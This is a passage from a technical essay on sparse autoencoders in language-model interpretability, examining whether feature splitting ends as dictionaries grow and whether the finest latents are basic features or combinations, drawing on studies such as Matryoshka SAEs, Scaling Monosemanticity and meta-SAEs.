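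Standard SAEs are badly suited to finding a set like this. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so a dictionary with one latent for commas and another for punctuation marks would need both to be active whenever a comma appeared. The SAE can use just one by giving the comma latent a direction that includes what commas share with other punctuation. The general punctuation latent then stops activating on commas, which researchers call feature absorption. If the same thing happens for every other mark, the general latent disappears, even though the network may still use the general feature.

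Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to prevent this. Their SAE contains a series of dictionaries, each inside the next like Russian dolls. On Gemma-2-2B, the smallest consisted of the first 2,048 latents, and the others of the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Apart from a term that discourages dead latents, the loss is

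loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and the sum runs over the five sizes. The smallest dictionary cannot rely on a comma latent that comes later in the list. It therefore has a reason to keep a general punctuation latent that is active on commas too, while the later latents can specialise.

The researchers first tried the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a specific feature could appear only if its more general parent was present. In the standard SAE, the parent latents did not activate when their children were active. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the planted features almost exactly, but the setup made this considerably easier. The SAE had as many latents as there were features, and training steered it towards the true average of 1.23 active features per example. The data also had 20 dimensions, so superposition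 was unnecessary.

They found a similar contrast in a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one that was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. At 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but also a general one that was still active on both names.

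Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B by testing how well the latents represented each token's first letter. With 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard SAE. The Matryoshka SAE used one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the standard SAE. However, it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70 per cent, against 72) and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

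These results strengthen the finite-set reading in two ways. First, the training loss may be what makes a general latent vanish from a wide dictionary, so splitting does not show that the general feature was unreal. Second, the results weaken the case for choosing width by task. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on almost all of the tests, while other designs often got worse. At least some of the apparent need for different widths therefore came from how researchers had trained the dictionaries.

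The reply is less successful at explaining which levels belong in the set. Between "dog" and "greyhound" there are hounds, racing dogs and short-haired dogs. With 30 breeds there are more than a billion possible non-empty groups (2^30 − 1), and almost any of them would suit some conceivable purpose. If all of these groups are features, the pooled list is finite but carries no information about the network. If only some are, the defender needs a rule for choosing them.

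The Matryoshka loss does not provide that rule. Bussmann and colleagues chose the number and sizes of the nested dictionaries. They also tested a version that draws the sizes at random during training, but they had to choose the distribution. A general latent survives because it helps the smaller dictionaries reconstruct activation vectors, and it could help whether or not the network treats the general category as a unit.

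The best candidate for a rule is again what the network uses. A little evidence suggests that the nested dictionaries do better by this rule. When the researchers fed reconstructions back into Gemma, the Matryoshka SAEs preserved its predictions about as well as their competitors did at higher L0, despite reconstructing the activations less accurately. But this compares whole dictionaries and doesn't show that the network uses any particular level. If a network responds separately to dogs and to greyhounds, and to almost none of the possible groups in between, a set with several levels would be a discovery about the network. If it responds a little differently at every grain, we again have to choose a threshold, and the grain claim applies again.

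## Does splitting stop as dictionaries grow?

If a network has a finite list of separate features, widening the dictionary should eventually stop producing new latents. The best-known width experiments on language models did not reach that point. This doesn't rule out a finite list, because the list could be so long that new latents keep appearing at every width researchers can train.

### From one million latents to 34 million

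Eight months after Bricken and colleagues published their work on a one-layer network, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activation vectors from the middle of the model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance.

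Some of the extra latents came from splitting. The narrowest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the widest had eleven. Others covered subjects that the narrowest dictionary had missed. For example, the two wider dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, and the narrowest had nothing similar nearby.

Many latents in the wider dictionaries were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as not being active on any of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of latents were dead in the narrowest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the widest. That left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents, so making the dictionary 32 times wider gave only about 12 times as many live latents.

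Dead latents don't necessarily show that a dictionary has run out of features to represent, because training problems also kill latents. Gao and colleagues had a far smaller share of dead latents in their largest GPT-4 dictionary, though the comparison is rough because the two language models differ. Also, a latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would usually be counted as dead, even if it worked perfectly.

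There was also direct evidence that the widest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. For each borough, they gave the model a prompt containing its name and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation specifically picked out that borough.

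Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found. That is plausible, but several other latents can together carry the information that a missing latent would. As they point out, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together be enough to identify New York City. The model might likewise represent some boroughs as combinations of more general features. It can list the boroughs, so it can tell them apart, but it could do this without a separate direction for each.

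### Common concepts get latents first

Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how often the concept appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts with one-word names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They then counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones usually did not.

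In every dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, a concept had about an even chance of having a latent if it appeared a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. If an SAE has to see each concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the training text would have to grow in proportion to the number of live latents.

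A finite set of features in the network would explain this pattern, since a dictionary with limited space would represent the common ones first. But the pattern would also appear if the network had no separate feature for each element. An SAE lowers its loss more by giving a latent to something common than to something rare, whether or not the network represents it as a unit.

Templeton and colleagues also could not tell whether the important frequency was a concept's frequency in Claude's training data or in the SAEs' training data, because the two were very similar. A researcher could separate them by training an SAE on text full of references to London. If latents for all the boroughs then appeared at a much smaller width, the order in which SAEs learn features would depend on the researcher's choice of text. This would not refute the finite-set reading, but it would make the number of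 latents at any given width a poor guide to the size of the set.

### Does the error reach a floor?

Reconstruction error gives another way to look for an endpoint. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results levels off, and for SAEs with 32 active latents its formula works out as

error ≈ 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20

where n is the width and an error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average vector. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. At 131,000 latents it is about 0.22, at 1 million it is 0.16, and at 16 million it is 0.10. The decline is slow, since halving this term takes a dictionary about 70 times as wide. The second term does not depend on width at all.

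The researchers had not expected to need a second term, but the formula fitted the results much worse without it. Their best guess was that activation vectors mix highly structured components with others that have very little structure, the extreme case being random noise.

SAEs trained on noise, in the form of random vectors with 768 dimensions, had an error that fell with dictionary width n as n^−0.04. On real activations from GPT-2 small, which also have 768 dimensions, the error fell as about n^−0.26. Doubling the width therefore removed about 16 per cent of the error on real activations and less than 3 per cent on noise. At that rate, halving the error on noise would take a dictionary about 33 million times as wide. Over any range of widths that researchers can test, they could not distinguish such a slow decline from an error that had stopped falling.

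So the constant term is weak evidence that splitting eventually stops. It might not be constant, and it depends on the number of active latents, which the researcher chooses. With 128 active latents, the formula puts it at about 18 per cent. Even if the error does have a floor, latents could keep splitting while the error barely changed, as they presumably would in a dictionary trained on noise, where there are no features to find.

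The information the SAE leaves out affects the language model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, GPT-4's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

### The part of the error that width leaves behind

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what SAEs fail to reconstruct. They used SAEs that other groups had trained on the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activation vectors. For each vector x, they calculated the error vector, x minus its reconstruction. They then tried to predict the error vector from x with a single linear map.

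The researchers use a linear map because a missing feature with its own direction should leave an error that such a map can roughly predict. Features that a wider dictionary could still pick up should therefore appear in the predictable part of the error. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, is less likely to consist of such features.

The linear map accounted for between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. The part it predicted shrank as dictionaries grew wider with L0 held steady, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers of both Gemma models. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, though there were fewer SAEs to compare. If the trend in the middle layers continues, even a very wide dictionary will not remove this part of the error.

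Further experiments suggest that the division is real, although the differences are not large. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. They also replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for better latent strengths. This reduced the total error a little but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not its cause.

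Noise does not seem to be a complete explanation either. When the researchers added the nonlinear error back to the reconstructions, Gemma's predictions improved roughly in proportion to how much they restored. If the error were noise that the network ignored, restoring it should have made no difference.

Wide dictionaries also had large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a narrow SAE's error, multiplied by a constant, predicted much of the variation in a wide SAE's error across tokens. This suggests either that difficult tokens have many rare features, each adding a little to the error, or that much of the error does not come from missing features. If each token's error came from one or two missing features, a wider dictionary should have sharply improved the tokens whose features gained latents and left the others unchanged, but the improvement was more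 even.

If the set of true features is finite, this makes an endpoint to splitting harder to recognise. Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature that has its own direction would have an error well above zero, so nobody could tell from the error alone that the dictionary was complete.

### New latents or finer versions of old ones?

A lower error also does not show whether a wider dictionary covers something new or describes the same things in more detail. Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to find out, and applied it to their eight GPT-2 SAEs, each twice as wide as the one before.

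For each latent in the wider of two dictionaries, the researchers first compute the cosine similarity between its direction and that of every latent in the narrower one, and keep the highest value. If this value is below 0.7, they call the latent novel. If it is higher, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the narrower dictionary already has a similar latent.

They chose this threshold after adding the latents of the SAE with 1,536 entries, one at a time, to the SAE with 768. Latents with a similarity below about 0.7 tended to reduce the error, which means they supplied information the narrow SAE lacked. Latents with a higher similarity tended to increase it, because the combined SAE was adding the same information twice.

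The researchers could then turn a narrow SAE into a wider one in two stages. First they added all the novel latents, which raised L0. Then they linked each reconstruction latent to every narrow latent it closely resembled, and within each linked group they replaced all the narrow latents with the wide ones at once. If one narrow latent was linked to two wide ones, they replaced it with both. These swaps usually lowered L0, so the wider dictionary represented much the same information with fewer active latents.

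In the step from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the wider dictionary's latents (43 per cent) were novel, and the other 879 were reconstruction latents. Adding the novel latents reduced the error by almost 10 per cent. The full step reduced it by 18 per cent, so new information accounts for about half of the improvement. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, only about 6 per cent of latents fell below the threshold, so retraining alone does not explain so many novel latents.

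One of the novel latents, active on the phrase "make sure", captured something the narrower dictionary had missed. The most similar latents in that dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. On tokens where it was active, the narrow SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, and the wider SAE's was 0.29 higher.

This is good evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, but it is less clear that each novel latent matches a feature of the network. An SAE trained on pure noise also reconstructs better with more latents, and some of those extra latents would probably pass the same test. The threshold is also not a natural boundary. The researchers lowered it to 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, so a latent with a similarity of 0.5 would count as a reconstruction latent there but as novel in the other model. Some reconstruction latents resembled several narrow latents at once,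 which suggests they might be combinations.

The gains from width do get smaller across the eight SAEs. The first doubling cut the error by 18 per cent and the last by 6 per cent. However, all eight were trained on the same 300 million tokens, which is about 390,000 tokens per latent for the narrowest dictionary and 3,000 for the widest. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to fully train an SAE on GPT-2 small grows roughly as n^0.6, where n is the number of latents. At that rate, the widest dictionary would need about 18 times as many tokens as the narrowest. Their SAEs had a different design, so the figure may not carry over exactly, but some of the slowdown could come from too little training.

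### A plateau in a very small network

With a simple enough task, we can tell roughly when a dictionary has too many features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three versions of a task called sparse parity, in which the network must report whether the number of ones among four particular binary digits is odd or even. The network has a limited number of useful things to represent, so a feature count that grows without limit must be wrong.

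The researchers trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents, or half to 16 times the number of neurons, and varied the sparsity penalty. When the penalty was 0.1 or more, their count of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. When it was 0.01, the count was still rising at the largest width. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. The researchers compare the weak-penalty case to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter.

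Here the dictionary grew without the feature count growing, which gives the finite-set reading some support. But the same task produced both a plateau and what looked like endless growth, depending on how strong a penalty the researchers chose. They attribute the growth to the SAE cutting single features into meaningless pieces, and for such a simple task they are probably right. A language model has no known limit on its number of features. If the count keeps rising there, the penalty might be too weak or the network might have more features. Choosing a stronger penalty because it produces a plateau would assume that the set of features is finite.

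The count itself also needs some care, because it is not the number of active latents. Bereska and colleagues calculate each latent's share p_i of the total activation strength and then the number of "effective features":

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If ten latents have equal shares, F is 10. If those ten together have 99 per cent of the total and another thousand share the remaining 1 per cent, F rises only to about 11, although the dictionary has 1,010 latents in use. F can therefore level off while the number of rare latents keeps growing, and in a language model most of the growth is likely to be in rare latents. The researchers advise using F to compare networks under identical settings, because its absolute value changes with the design of the SAE.

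### How close to the end would we have to be?

None of the language-model experiments found a point at which splitting stops. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) provides a simple model for working out what the results would look like if there were such a point, which helps us judge how much the failure to find one tells us.

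In the simplest version, every feature is either present at full strength or absent, feature directions are at right angles to each other, and each latent responds to only one feature. Each occurrence of a feature adds 1 to the loss if no latent represents it, and a smaller amount, λ, if one does. A second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further. With N latents, the loss is therefore lowest with one latent for each of the N most common features, which fits the pattern that Templeton and colleagues observed. Michaud and colleagues also assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α). If there are infinitely many features, the avoidable part of the loss then falls as N^−α.

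Now suppose that α is 0.5 and the network has exactly M features. The share of all feature occurrences that a dictionary with N latents misses is

(sum of i^−1.5 from N + 1 to M) ÷ (sum of i^−1.5 from 1 to M)

For large N, the numerator is close to 2/√N − 2/√M and the denominator is close to 2.612. If the list is infinite, the 2/√M term disappears. The results below use M = 1 billion.

| Latents | Missed, if there are a billion features | Missed, if the list is endless |
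|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.074% | 0.077% |
| 10 million | 0.022% | 0.024% |
| 100 million | 0.0052% | 0.0077% |
| 500 million | 0.0010% | 0.0034% |

At 1 million latents, the finite and infinite lists give almost the same result. At 100 million, the finite list's result is about a third lower. The difference becomes obvious only when the dictionary has grown to a substantial fraction of the finite list's billion features. A researcher who saw steady improvement up to 34 million latents and stopped there would therefore have learned very little about whether the list ends.

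The model also predicts that the missed share falls faster and faster near the end of the curve, because each new latent removes a larger fraction of the few features that remain. The missed share falls roughly as N^−0.52 at 1 million latents and as N^−1.7 at 500 million. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted gets flatter instead, so the exhaustion of a list of discrete features does not explain the flattening.

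The flattening would also make a real endpoint hard to see. In this example, a finite list and an endless one differ by 0.0025 percentage points at 100 million latents, and a researcher would have to detect that difference on top of an error floor of around 20 per cent.

These numbers depend strongly on α, and 0.5 may be too high. If α were 0.5, the frequency a concept needs to get a latent should have fallen about 40-fold between the narrowest and widest of the Claude dictionaries. It fell roughly 12-fold, about as much as the number of live latents grew, which suggests that α is near zero. Michaud and colleagues mention a different, very speculative estimate of 0.07 to 0.34, based on the rate at which language models improve with size.

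They also ranked the latents in two SAEs for Gemma by how often each is active. Frequency fell as rank to the power of −0.74 in one SAE and −0.57 in the other. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but in their formula the power is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. Frequencies could not keep falling this slowly forever, because the average number of features present on a token would then be infinite. Either the list ends or the decline gets steeper further down. However, the measurement covers only the latents ranked from 100 to 10,000, and latents may not correspond to features one for one.

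A smaller α makes a finite list of features easier to detect in one way. If α is 0.1 and there are a billion features, a dictionary with 1 million latents misses about 13 per cent of occurrences, compared with 24 per cent if the list is endless. But nobody knows α in advance, and at that width the finite list gives a curve that falls roughly as N^−0.2, as an endless list with an α of 0.2 would. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to show that the decline gets steeper as the dictionary grows, even though width does not remove part of the error.

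The experiments do make it unlikely that the list of true features is short. If Claude 3 Sonnet had only 100,000 features at the layer that Templeton and colleagues studied, and surplus latents went unused, about nine tenths of the latents in their smallest dictionary should have been dead, but only 2 per cent were. This argument fails if an SAE uses its surplus latents to split features that have no parts, as seems to have happened in the sparse-parity networks when the penalty was weak.

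Someone could test for this in the Claude dictionaries. If the discrete model is right, the eleven San Francisco latents must be eleven separate features, and each should be more common than the London boroughs that had no latent. That is quite possible, since people write a lot about San Francisco. But if some of the eleven were rarer than the missing boroughs, the SAE would have split a familiar subject more finely while leaving more common features without a latent. That would contradict the discrete model, but not a version in which some features vary continuously.

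## Are the finest latents basic features or combinations?

We can enlarge a dictionary without finding anything new in the network, because the extra latents may stand for combinations of features that a smaller dictionary already covered. Researchers call such latents composite. For example, we learn little from a latent for blue squares if there are already latents for blue and for square, but an SAE can lower its loss by learning it.

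### Why a sparsity penalty rewards combinations

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. If the dictionary has nine latents, it can have one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, but the larger one has half the L0.

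The usual penalty on summed strengths also favours the nine latents. Suppose each feature has strength 1 and the directions for blue and square are at right angles. With six latents, the strengths for a blue square add up to 2. But the activation vector for a blue square has length √2, so a single latent pointing along it needs a strength of only about 1.41. The SAE therefore has a lower loss with nine latents, although the network has six features.

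The gap grows quickly with the number of attributes. With k attributes that each take m values, there are k × m basic features and m^k full combinations. Five attributes with ten values each give 50 basic features and 100,000 combinations. An SAE can also move gradually from basic features to full combinations, by merging attributes two or three at a time.

| How the five attributes are grouped | Latents needed | Active per input | Summed strength |
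|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 50 | 5 | 5.00 |
| One pair, three separate | 130 | 4 | 4.41 |
| Two pairs, one separate | 210 | 3 | 3.83 |
| One group of three, one pair | 1,100 | 2 | 3.15 |
| All five together | 100,000 | 1 | 2.24 |

Every dictionary in the table reconstructs the inputs perfectly, and each has a lower sparsity penalty than the one above it. Splitting can therefore continue as dictionaries grow very large, even if there are few basic features. Eight attributes with ten values each have only 80 basic features but 100 million combinations, about three times the width of the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents for combinations would not be dead, so the small number of dead latents in the smallest Claude dictionary is weaker evidence that Claude has a long list of features.

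However, real dictionaries are far from the bottom row. If wider dictionaries only merged features, L0 should fall as they grow, but it rose slightly in the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained. Their stitching experiments also suggest that wider dictionaries contain a mixture of composites and new information.

### How combinations crowd out rare features

Composite latents are more than a minor nuisance because they can take up space in the dictionary that could go to features that have no latent yet. Suppose a network has two common features that often occur together and one rare feature, and the SAE has three latents. We would like one latent for each feature. The SAE may instead learn one for the first common feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together, which leaves the rare feature without a latent.

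Whether this happens depends on the frequencies and on λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty. If the features have strength 1 and are at right angles, and λ is 0.1, a latent for the pair lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs, while a latent for the rare feature lowers it by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. The pair therefore gets the latent if it is more than about 16 times as common as the rare feature. If λ is 0.01, it must be about 170 times as common. A weaker penalty thus makes the rare feature more likely to get the latent, but the frequencies of ordinary words differ by far more than a factor of 170.

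A wider dictionary can use its extra latents for rare features or for more combinations of common ones. Two common features may occur together in many proportions, and a single direction fits only one proportion exactly. An SAE can therefore keep adding latents for the other proportions while rare features still have none.

Composites would also explain the clusters of similar latents that Bricken and colleagues found. They attributed the clusters to true features that have similar directions because they have similar effects. But suppose the network has separate features for the word "the", for topology and for complex analysis, all at right angles. Latents for "the" in topology and "the" in complex analysis would both include the direction for "the", so their cosine similarity would be 0.5. The SAE would then have created the cluster. A narrow dictionary would contain the most common combination,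 such as "the" in mathematical prose, and wider ones would add rarer combinations, which is the pattern Bricken and colleagues observed.

One proposed remedy is to penalise latents for pointing in similar directions. If the SAE still reconstructed the vectors well, that might suggest the network's own features are nearly at right angles, but it would not be conclusive, because an SAE could also reconstruct similar features by using one shared direction and a few small corrections.

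### The network that draws animals

In some networks, the basic variables might not be sparse. Critics of SAEs imagine a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw an animal from those numbers. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably have one latent for giraffes and another for elephants, and a wider SAE might add a latent for fat giraffes.

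These latents would be easy to interpret, and the researcher could use them to make the network draw a giraffe. But nothing in the later layers is specific to giraffes. If someone set the fifty variables to values that suit a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data had contained no unicorns. The fifty variables are the better description. An SAE is poorly suited to finding them because all fifty are in use for every drawing, and a wider SAE dictionary would be even worse at finding them.

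Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model does a huge number of different things, but only a few at once. Variables for describing animals would be inactive while the model worked on Latin grammar, so they would be sparse across all its inputs. A dictionary also has to cover every task, and it may not have room for a separate latent for each of a thousand animals when fifty latents could describe them all.

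This is a good reason to expect SAEs to work better on language models than on the animal network. But part of the reply depends on a shortage of latents, which a wider dictionary reduces. If the reply is correct, the dictionary closest to the network's own variables may have an intermediate width.

### Taking latents apart

If the latents of a wide SAE are combinations, we should be able to split them into parts. Leask and colleagues tried this by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on activation vectors. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each direction from a few of its own 2,304 latents, which they call meta-latents, and it used four on average.

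The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included ones for sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. To check whether such results were typical, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write explanations of the latents and meta-latents. They showed it the explanations of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents matched. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

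The meta-latents also resembled the latents of narrower SAEs. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Latents from narrow SAEs can therefore be combined to approximate those of wide ones.

The implications for GPT-2 are less clear, because the meta-SAE captured only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The description "famous German scientist" fits Max Planck as well as Einstein, so much of what distinguishes Einstein may lie in the other 45 per cent. That remainder could be a direction specific to Einstein, or a larger meta-SAE might break it down further.

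Einstein could be a feature in its own right even if a meta-SAE decomposed its latent perfectly. If features with similar effects have similar directions, an Einstein feature should point partly the same way as features for other scientists and other Germans, and a meta-SAE would decompose it into those shared directions. For example, a meta-SAE decomposed the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The association with California makes sense because Google has its headquarters there, but a Californian city is not a component of Android.

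The finest latents seemed to have no simpler description, which was one reason to think they were basic. The experiment removes that reason, but it doesn't establish that the meta-latents are basic. Meta-SAEs also have a width and a sparsity setting, and different settings would presumably give different meta-latents.

### When a combination is a unit of its own

Bricken and colleagues considered whether their many latents for "the" were only combinations. In what they call a compositional code, the network represents "the" and physics separately, while in a local code it has a unit for each pairing, such as "the" in physics. They accepted that the sparsity penalty might make a compositional network look local, because local codes are sparser. But they thought the network probably uses a local code to some extent.

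Their reason is that separate features limit how sharp the network's predictions can be. In a one-layer network, each feature adds to the score of every possible next token, and the network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. Adding scores therefore multiplies odds. Suppose "the" alone makes "Lagrangian" 5 times as likely, relative to some other word, and a physics context alone makes it 100 times as likely. With only these two features, "the" in a physics context has to make it 500 times as likely.

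If the correct figure is 5,000, the network can't reach it by strengthening either feature, because that would spoil its predictions where the feature occurs alone. It needs something that responds to the pair and supplies the missing factor of 10. A clearer case is the word "die", which is an article in German but refers to death or dice in English. Adding a general preference for German words to the effects of the English word would give poor predictions.

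This argument suggests a test that doesn't depend on how finely anyone wants to describe the network. A pairing is a unit of its own to the extent that its effect differs from the sum of its parts' effects. The argument is strongest for a one-layer network, where features feed directly into the predictions. In a deeper network, later layers can combine "the" with physics, so an earlier layer can keep the two separate. The network could also benefit from some local units even if not all of the hundred or more latents for "the" are local units.

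### Choosing the shortest description

Several researchers have tried to remove unwanted splitting by changing the standard for a good dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose the SAE that can describe the activations in the fewest bits at a fixed level of error. The number of bits per token is at most roughly

L0 × (bits per strength + log₂ width)

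The second term in the brackets is the cost of specifying which latent is active, and it grows with the dictionary. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the total is about 1,405 bits. A dictionary with a latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but the formula gives it about 2,000 bits. (The paper has 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.)

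A simple example shows how this standard can discourage composites. Two features, A and B, are each either present or absent. The SAE can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three latents always have a lower L0 if A and B ever occur together. To compare description lengths, Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the entropy of each latent, which for a latent active with probability p is

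H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose A and B each occur on 10 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together on 1 per cent, and adding a third latent for the combination raises the description length from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per input. If they occur together on 8 per cent, the third latent lowers it from 0.94 to 0.69 bits. The third latent shortens the description when the pair is more than about two and a half times as common as it would be by chance.

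Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the method to MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with many active latents found small fragments of digits, and wide SAEs with few active latents found something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description found pen strokes, which several digits can share.

But these SAEs learned from the images themselves, so there was no network whose features they could have matched. Description length depends on how often things occur together in the data, not on what a network does with them. In the colour and shape example, suppose that every input has one colour and one shape and that all nine combinations are equally common. The entropy formula gives 5.5 bits for the six basic latents and 4.5 for the nine combinations. Now suppose that each colour and each shape appears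 independently on 10 per cent of inputs. The description then takes 2.8 bits with the six basic latents and 2.9 with a dictionary that also separates out the combinations. The preferred dictionary would change even though the same network could process both sets of inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not claim that their latents are the true factors.

### Is there a correct L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that many SAEs mix features because their L0 is wrong. In one experiment, they made artificial vectors from five features at right angles, each present 40 per cent of the time, so that two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another SAE started with the correct features but had its L0 set to 1.8. During training, its latents for the other four features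 each took on part of the first feature's direction.

When the correlations were negative, the latents instead included a negative component of the correlated features. In a language model, this could produce a latent for French poetry that points slightly away from the Harry Potter feature, just because the two rarely occur together.

A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Training to reduce error therefore leads away from the correct dictionary. An L0 that was too low damaged every latent. An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

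The right L0 could also remove the incentive for composites. If an SAE can use two latents on every coloured shape, it can reconstruct a blue square perfectly with one latent for blue and one for square, so adding a latent for blue squares wouldn't improve the reconstruction. But SAEs for language models never reconstruct activations perfectly, so some incentive remains. If one latent covers two features, the SAE can use another latent to reduce the error elsewhere.

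To estimate the right L0 for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how strongly the latents' directions line up with arbitrary inputs. Most latents should be unrelated to a given input, so strong alignment suggests that the latents are mixtures. On the artificial data, the measure was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks when L0 was around 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, which may be why some of their latents are composites. This could apply to the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues took apart, although a smaller model may need a lower L0.

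A single correct L0 would support the finite-set reading, because the researcher would have one less choice to make. With one SAE design, L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties, much like the plateau a defender of that reading hopes to find. But the data was artificial, and the dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features. The results for Gemma were less consistent, with some latents seeming purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

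### Which latents can coexist?

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, works out which latents can appear together in a dictionary that minimises the loss. The analysis ignores the limits of the encoder and assumes that the SAE can always find the best strengths. For two latents that are each sometimes inactive, the main condition is that

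−cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values of (z₂ − m) / m on inputs where z₁ = 0

where θ is the angle between their directions, z₁ and z₂ are their strengths, and m is the average of z₂.

Let the first latent be "dog" and the second "labrador". Whenever the dog latent is inactive, the labrador latent is inactive too, so (z₂ − m) / m is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ to be 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both as separate latents, even if the network uses both features. It can instead have a latent for each breed, or a dog latent that is inactive on labradors. The second outcome is feature absorption, and *A is for Absorption* suggests that changing an SAE's width or sparsity is not enough to prevent it.

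The condition does not exclude composites. The six latents for colours and shapes satisfy it when compared two at a time, and so do the nine latents for combinations. But the nine have the lower loss if the dictionary is large enough to hold them. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents and a very small λ, the best dictionary has one latent for each direction in which the data lie from the baseline. The colour and shape example has nine such directions, so splitting would stop at nine latents. A researcher who treated this plateau as the number of true features would count nine features in a network that has six.

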